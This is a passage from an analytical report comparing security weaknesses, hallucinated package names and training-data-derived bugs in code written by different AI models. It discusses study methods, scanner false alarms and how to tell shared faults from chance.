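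The prompts also made some of the weaknesses more likely. Kahn and Hastings asked for a scraper that takes a web address from the user, and the simplest such program fetches whatever address it receives. SSRF then results from a missing check. The prompts did not mention security, and three assistants can all leave out a check without sharing a misconception. The circle fault in the launch interceptor programs was different, because the agents wrote the wrong geometry. The reason makes little difference to a firm deciding whether to switch assistants, because all three scrapers had the weakness.

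Nobody confirmed these findings by hand, and a single AI reviewer limited to listing five problems will tend to pick the same well-known ones each time. The reviewer also decided which findings to merge, and merging them into broader classes would have produced more overlap. Some of the 17 are barely vulnerabilities, such as dead code (code that the program never runs), which scored 4.8 on a ten-point severity scale, compared with 9.3 for SSRF. Microsoft has long built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so ChatGPT and Copilot may be closely related.

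### Larger studies

Four larger studies also found the same classes of weakness in code from different models, most of which are now old. Tihanyi and colleagues collected about 331,000 C programs from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemma, Mistral, Llama 2, Code Llama and two Falcon models. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) covers Java programs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, OpenCoder-8B and Llama 3.2 90B. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight smaller models that anyone can download. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and small versions of Code Llama, WizardCoder and Mistral.

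| Study | Models | Tasks | Weaknesses found in every model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tihanyi and colleagues | 9 | C programs on randomly chosen topics | Buffer overflow when reading input; use of null pointers; arithmetic overflow |
| *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* | 5 | The same 4,442 Java assignments | Path traversal and injection; passwords in the code; badly configured encryption; unsafe reading of XML files; poor handling of input and output errors |
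| Shahid and colleagues | 10 | The same 84 C and C++ prompts | Unchecked results of function calls; writing to memory without checking the size |
| Ji and colleagues | 5 | The same 67 C prompts | Invalid use of pointers; buffer overflow; memory leaks |

A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data to a reserved block of memory than the block can hold, which may let an attacker take control of the program. A pointer holds a memory address. A null pointer doesn't point to any valid data, so a program that tries to read or write through one normally crashes.

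None of the four studies reports how often different models had the same flaw in the same task. Tihanyi and colleagues did not use a common list of tasks. Each request randomly combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited". Kahn and Hastings cite Tihanyi and colleagues' results as a larger example of models converging on the same weaknesses, but programs for different tasks can only show that a class of weakness is widespread. Different models rarely wrote nearly identical programs. After removing near-copies within each model's output, Tihanyi and colleagues found only 283 more when they searched across models. The other three studies used common tasks, but they report only totals for each model.

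The number of tasks on which each model writes vulnerable code isn't enough to determine how many of those tasks they share. Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* reports that the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks in 2025 and found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases. If two models each wrote vulnerable code for 36 of the 80 tasks, they could have failed on the same 36 tasks or have no failed tasks in common. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 16 failed tasks (36 × 36/80).

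The CSET prompts would make a better test than the published rates suggest. Ji and colleagues took them from a collection that other researchers had designed to provoke particular weaknesses, and about 48% of the resulting programs contained a bug that the checking tool could detect. If each model independently produced a buggy program on 48% of the prompts, all five would do so on fewer than two of the 67 prompts, on average. Counting the prompts on which all five did produce a buggy program would take little extra work.

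In the Java study, vulnerabilities were rare enough that an overlap of even 50 assignments would stand out. SonarQube, which checks code against about 550 rules, reported 141 vulnerabilities in Claude Sonnet 4's programs and 112 in GPT-4o's. If no program had more than one and the two models' mistakes were unrelated, both models would have a vulnerability on about 3.6 of the 4,442 assignments (141 × 112/4,442).

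*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* attributes the common weaknesses to insecure code in the models' training data. This is plausible. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the checking tool that both Tihanyi's and CSET's researchers used, describes the defects in AI-written C programs as similar to those in human code, which fits this explanation. But the five models would also share classes of weakness if the assignments offered many chances to make those mistakes.

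The Java study is also weaker evidence than it seems that tests miss security problems. Its figure of 2.11 "issues per passing task" for Claude Sonnet 4 is the total number of issues in all 4,442 programs, including those that would fail their tests, divided by the estimated number that would pass. Most of these issues concern style or maintainability, not security.

### What the checking tools count

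Agreement between models can come partly from the tool used to check their code. The C results come from ESBMC, which searches mathematically for an input that makes a program misbehave. Tihanyi and colleagues used it and found a vulnerability in at least 62% of the programs. The share ranged from 51% for Llama 2 to 67% for Gemma. They call this difference minor, although the paper *ESBMC* describes the rates as varying "substantially".

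For every model, one of the three most frequent findings was a buffer overflow in scanf, a C function that reads what the user types. This is a real danger when a program reads text without limiting its length. But ESBMC also reported two such overflows in GPT-4's adding program, which reads only whole numbers. A whole number is stored in a fixed amount of space, so reading one can't cause this kind of overflow, although a number that is too large can still cause errors. Some of the agreement between models may therefore come from how ESBMC treats scanf rather than from exploitable flaws.

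Classes can also overlap with one another. Shahid and colleagues counted weaknesses by CWE number, and five numbers appeared in all ten models' code when the prompts included no special security instructions. Two of the five, CWE-252 and CWE-253, concern unchecked and wrongly checked results of function calls. Their counts were identical for eight models and differed by one for the other two. The other three concern writing to memory without enough care about size, and their counts were almost identical. The tool was probably giving several numbers to the same lines of code, so the five classes look more like two habits. Treating them as five separate agreements between models would exaggerate how much the models have in common.

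Different tools can report very different results for the same code. CodeQL, the main tool in this study, reported weaknesses in 34% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's files, while Snyk Code, which has far fewer rules for C and C++, found none. No CWE number appeared in the results of all three tools that Shahid and colleagues used.

### When every system fails the same prompt

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), from the security company IOActive, comes closest to measuring whether different models produce the same weakness in the same task. Flood gave 730 prompts that did not mention security to 27 systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, many smaller models, and the coding tools Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. Automated detectors judged the code.

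Flood reports results by language and type of weakness, and some of these categories contain only one prompt. In eight of the single-prompt categories, including SQL injection in JavaScript and insecure cryptography in Go and Rust, the detectors found the weakness in all 27 systems' code. Counting the categories with several prompts as well, all 27 systems failed on at least 27 of the 730 prompts. If each system had a 50% chance of failing a prompt, independently of the others, they would all fail together on about one prompt in 134 million.

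The systems' results on the same prompt are therefore clearly related, but the systems may not share a blind spot. The prompt may leave little room for a secure answer, or the detector may flag safe code. One of the eight cases was an Android program without certificate pinning, an extra precaution that many secure apps omit. A shared blind spot is most doubtful where every system fails, including Codex with additional security instructions, which did best overall.

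Chance also affects which systems fail. Flood had 20 models repeat their tests five times with the randomness setting turned up. On 13.8% of the tests, the same model wrote fully secure code in one run and fully vulnerable code in another. A study with one attempt per task, like that of Kahn and Hastings, can't show whether a result is typical of the model or due to chance.

### What a proper test would record

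A proper test would run the same set of attack inputs against every model's program for a given task and record which attacks succeed. This would show whether two programs share the same flaw or only have flaws of the same class, and it would rule out the detectors' false alarms. Kahn and Hastings suggest attacking their scripts in a controlled environment as the next step, along with more attempts per prompt.

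Researchers could collect several programs from each model and compare how often one attack works on two programs by the same model with how often it works on two programs by different models. Suppose an attack on a scraper task succeeds against both programs in 80% of same-model pairs. If the figure for mixed pairs is also about 80%, switching models offers no protection on that task, but if it is 20%, switching helps a great deal. Researchers could also use these results to identify weaknesses particular to one model.

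To find out why models share a flaw, researchers would also need a baseline that accounts for task difficulty. On the Java assignments, an overlap of 50 between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o would be about fourteen times the 3.6 expected by chance. But many assignments may involve no files, passwords or encryption, and so offer little opportunity for a vulnerability. If vulnerabilities could occur in only 300 of the 4,442 assignments, the expected overlap would be 141 × 112/300, or about 53, and an overlap of 50 would be unremarkable.

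Estimating difficulty from the models' own results makes a mistake common to all the models look like a hard task, as Jo and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Programs by human developers for the same tasks would provide an outside comparison. If people left out the scraper's address check as often as the models did, the task or the wording of the prompt would be the likely cause. If most people included the check but nearly all the models left it out, the weakness would be specific to the models.

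## Which bad habits belong to one model and which are common to many

A second model is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) concludes that different models, and even different sizes of the same model, tended to produce different types of bug on the same task. The survey, since extended to June 2026, covers 126 studies. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found some faults mainly in a few of the twelve models they studied.

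The support for this conclusion is thin. Gao and colleagues cite only two of the 126 studies for it. GPT models appear in 108 of the studies, while Claude and Gemini models each appear in fewer than a tenth. The bug types are also broad, such as syntax errors or logic errors, and two versions with different types of bug can still fail on the same input.

### Flaws that recur with the same feature

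Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked for habits in 1,050 web applications by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Composer 1 and Grok Code. Each model built 175 applications of five types: online shops, internal business tools, social networks, blogs and dashboards. For each model, 125 of the applications came from 25 tasks, each worded in five ways. All six models worked inside the coding tool Cursor, so Cursor can't explain the differences between them, though it might explain some of what they had in common.

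The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep searched the code for known patterns of weakness. Another program then used clues like the names of nearby functions to link each finding to one of 59 features that a visitor can see, such as logging in, uploading a file or paying. The researchers counted each combination of feature and weakness, such as a login that relies on predictable random numbers, at most once per application.

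To measure recurrence, they took a group of applications by one model and calculated

combinations found in at least two applications / combinations found in at least one.

Feature recurrence, rephrasing persistence and domain recurrence each measure the share of different combinations in a group that occur in more than one application. If a group contains ten different combinations and four of them occur in more than one application, the result is 40%. For feature recurrence, the group is all the applications with a given feature; for rephrasing persistence, it is the applications written from the five wordings of one task; and for domain recurrence, it is all the applications of one type. Each measure is then averaged over features, tasks or types. Cross-domain transfer is the share of the combinations in one type of application that also occur in at least one application of another type.

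| Model | Feature recurrence | Rephrasing persistence | Domain recurrence | Cross-domain transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 25% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| Composer 1 | 44% | 36% | 46% | 57% |
| Grok Code | 31% | 12% | 28% | 57% |

Composer repeated itself most when the wording of a task changed, and Grok least. But even with Composer, nearly two-thirds of the combinations appeared in only one of the five applications built for a task, so much of what looks like a habit in a single application may be chance. No model received exactly the same wording twice, so the effect of chance can't be separated from the effect of wording.

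Transfer was higher than domain recurrence for all six models, by about 17 points on average. Kordonsky and colleagues take this as a sign that many flaws are habits of the model and don't depend on the type of application. The comparison is uneven, however, because a combination must appear a second time among the applications of one type to count towards domain recurrence, but only once among the applications of the four other types to count towards transfer.

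Suppose a flaw occurs at random in 1% of applications of every type, and each type has 25 applications. If the flaw appears in at least one online shop, the chance that it appears in two or more is about 12%, but the chance that it appears in at least one of the other 100 applications is 63%. A gap in favour of transfer is therefore no evidence of a habit. But the transfer scores do show that about half of the combinations aren't confined to one type of application.

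### Does one model's profile predict another's flaws?

Kordonsky and colleagues also compiled a profile of each model, listing the weaknesses most closely associated with each feature. They tested the profiles on applications they had not used to compile them. A scanner checked each application for weaknesses, and coverage is the share of the kinds it found that the profile had predicted.

Replacing the right profile with that of another model, chosen at random, reduced coverage of Semgrep's findings by 16.4 points, or by a factor of 1.36. These figures imply a fall from about 62% to about 46%. The profiles therefore differ between models, but another model's profile still predicted nearly three-quarters as much as the right one, so most of what made the flaws predictable was common to several models.

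Grok was more distinctive than Composer or Claude. With the wrong profile, the share of applications with at least one correct prediction fell by 25.7 percentage points for Grok, 14.3 for Composer and 13.8 for Claude.

For account registration, five of the six published profiles, all except Gemini 3 Pro's, list a missing limit on how often someone can repeat a request. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come from different companies but have the same two leading weaknesses for password logins. Neither weakness is in the other four models' login entries. The profiles may understate what the models share, because the ranking method penalises weaknesses that occur with many features.

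All these results depend on the scanners. In a manual check of a sample, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine. A scanner raises the same false alarm whenever the same harmless code appears, so, as with ESBMC's warnings about scanf, the result can look like a habit, whether common to all the models or peculiar to one. Kordonsky and colleagues think such errors make their measures conservative, which would be true if the false alarms were random rather than repeated.

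### Package names that don't exist

Invented package names are easier to check. A package is ready-made software that a program can use, and developers usually download packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes tell developers to install packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because anyone can register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

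Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from sixteen models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek and Mistral. Nearly 20% of the packages the models recommended did not exist, and there were 205,474 different invented names. Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did.

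*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) cites the earlier experiment's finding that 81% of the different names were each invented by only one model. The other 19% came from two or more. But this figure counts each name once, whether one model invented it a single time or several models invented it hundreds of times.

Churilov gave the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. The models invented 2,282 different names, 104 of which were invented by all five. Those 104 were under 5% of the names but made up 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports a similar pattern for invented "skills", which are add-ons that give a coding agent extra instructions. The models invented a great many different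 names, but the shared ones made up a large part of the total.

Churilov also measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of names that both invented by the number that either invented. The average was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had by far the highest overlap, at 0.34 (344 names out of 1,005). The two Claude models had one of the lowest, at 0.18, so choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee less overlap than choosing two from the same company.

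A name that several models invent is more useful to an attacker because one malicious package can reach the users of all of them. A developer who asks a second model to check the first one's suggestion may get the same name. Such attacks still seem rare. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of the packages contained malware. Registries also block some names, and outsiders can't register four of the 104 because they belong to an organisation's reserved section of npm.

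### Bugs in the training data

If several models learn from the same faulty code, they may all reproduce its faults. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) examined how much such exposure matters. They took 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, along with the fixes programmers later made, and searched for both the buggy and fixed versions in Stack v2, a huge public collection of code.

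The models were StarCoder2 in three sizes, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. All are small, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and their training code came mainly from Stack v2. Few developers of stronger models publish their training data, so the same test isn't possible for GPT or Claude.

The probabilities that a model assigns to a statement's fragments can be combined in several ways to measure its preference for the bug or the correction. The table shows two of these methods for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2.

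| Found in the training data | Share of the 16,899 pairs | Correction preferred, by average probability | Correction preferred, by least likely fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 67% | 54% | 76% |
| Both versions | 13% | 49% | 73% |
| Only the correction | 14% | 60% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 38% | 78% |

The model gave a higher average probability to whichever version, buggy or corrected, had been in its training data. When the two versions were compared by their least likely fragment, the corrected one scored higher in every case, and by the widest margin when the data contained only the bug, so this second measure evidently reflects something other than memorization.

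Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave each model the code preceding a faulty statement and collected five continuations. In every category, the models reproduced the exact bug much more often than the exact correction. They did so most often when only the bug was in the training data and least often when neither version was. Exposure to the correction alone helped StarCoder2 slightly and SmolLM3 hardly at all.

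Exposure therefore seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, since models also favored the buggy version when the search had found neither version. One reason may be the choice of examples. Each bug was a programmer's real mistake that had survived long enough to enter a project, so it was probably a natural thing to write at that point.

Differences between the bugs could also explain part of the apparent effect of exposure. Bugs that appeared in the training data without their corrections had lasted for an average of 14,152 changes to the project, compared with 4,735 for those where neither the bug nor its correction appeared. Models may be especially likely to produce bugs that programmers overlook for so long, whether or not those bugs were in the training data.

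The kind of bug also mattered. When the mistake was a wrong number, Mellum gave the correction a higher probability than the bug (by the geometric mean of the probabilities) in 87 of 118 pairs if only the correction was in the training data, but in 56 of 158 if only the bug was. When the mistake was a wrong operator, such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", all the models favored the correction regardless of which versions were in the training data. The reason may be that the surrounding code often shows which operator is right but rarely shows whether a time limit should be 30 or 60 seconds.

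The experiment makes shared training data a plausible cause of faults that models have in common. It did not measure whether different models reproduced the same bugs, so it doesn't show how many common faults have this cause.

### Training data, difficult tasks or ordinary mistakes

Shared faults could also come from hard or unclear tasks, or from reasoning errors that people make too. These explanations lead to different predictions.

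| Explanation | Wrong outputs from different models | People given the same task | What should remove the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common training data | The same, even in arbitrary details | Make the mistake less often, unless they use the same sources | Removing the faulty examples from the data |
| Hard or unclear tasks | Often different, unless the wording invites one misreading | Fail in the same places | A simpler or clearer specification |
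| Reasoning errors that people also make | Usually the same | Make the same mistake | A warning about the mistake, or a model that reasons better |

The explanations overlap, because mistakes that people often make will also be common in the code they publish. Some findings still help to distinguish between the explanations.

Difficulty alone can't explain why five models invented the same 104 package names. It could explain why they all missed the right name, but not why they agreed on a wrong one when there were countless others to choose from. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, which then enters every company's training data, or the models may extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. A person could make the second mistake too. More than half of the 104 names are also one character away from the name of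 a real package, as typing errors often are. The shared names are good evidence of a common cause, but they don't show whether that cause is copying or similar reasoning.

Missing security checks fit the unclear-task explanation better, as they did in the scripts that Kahn and Hastings studied. One prompt in the web application experiment asks for a platform where users can log in and specifies a light salmon background, but it doesn't mention security either. If this explanation is right, adding a sentence about security should remove much of the overlap. Kordonsky and colleagues did not test this.

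The enclosing-circle fault is harder to classify. The specification was clear on that point, yet agents from several companies made the same mistake, which suggests either shared training data or a reasoning error that is easy to make. Training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes code with the mistake could distinguish these explanations. This would be expensive for a large model but feasible for one the size of StarCoder2.

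There is some evidence that the mistakes left in models' code are becoming more like people's. A survey by Gao and colleagues found that low-level bugs became rarer as GPT models improved, while logic errors persisted, though researchers have studied some of these models far more than others. The survey also describes a questionnaire answered by 34 practitioners and researchers. The bugs in AI-written code that they found hard to diagnose, such as misunderstandings and missed edge cases, were also the most like human mistakes.

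But models don't automatically inherit people's mistakes. In the 3n+1 problem studied by Almeida and colleagues, people's programs failed far more often than the commercial models' programs when the larger number came first, although public code presumably contains this mistake many times. A likely reason is that companies also train their models on programming tasks with tests, which can correct a bad habit even if it is common in public code. If so, the faults most likely to remain common to many models are those that tests rarely catch, such as the enclosing-circle fault.
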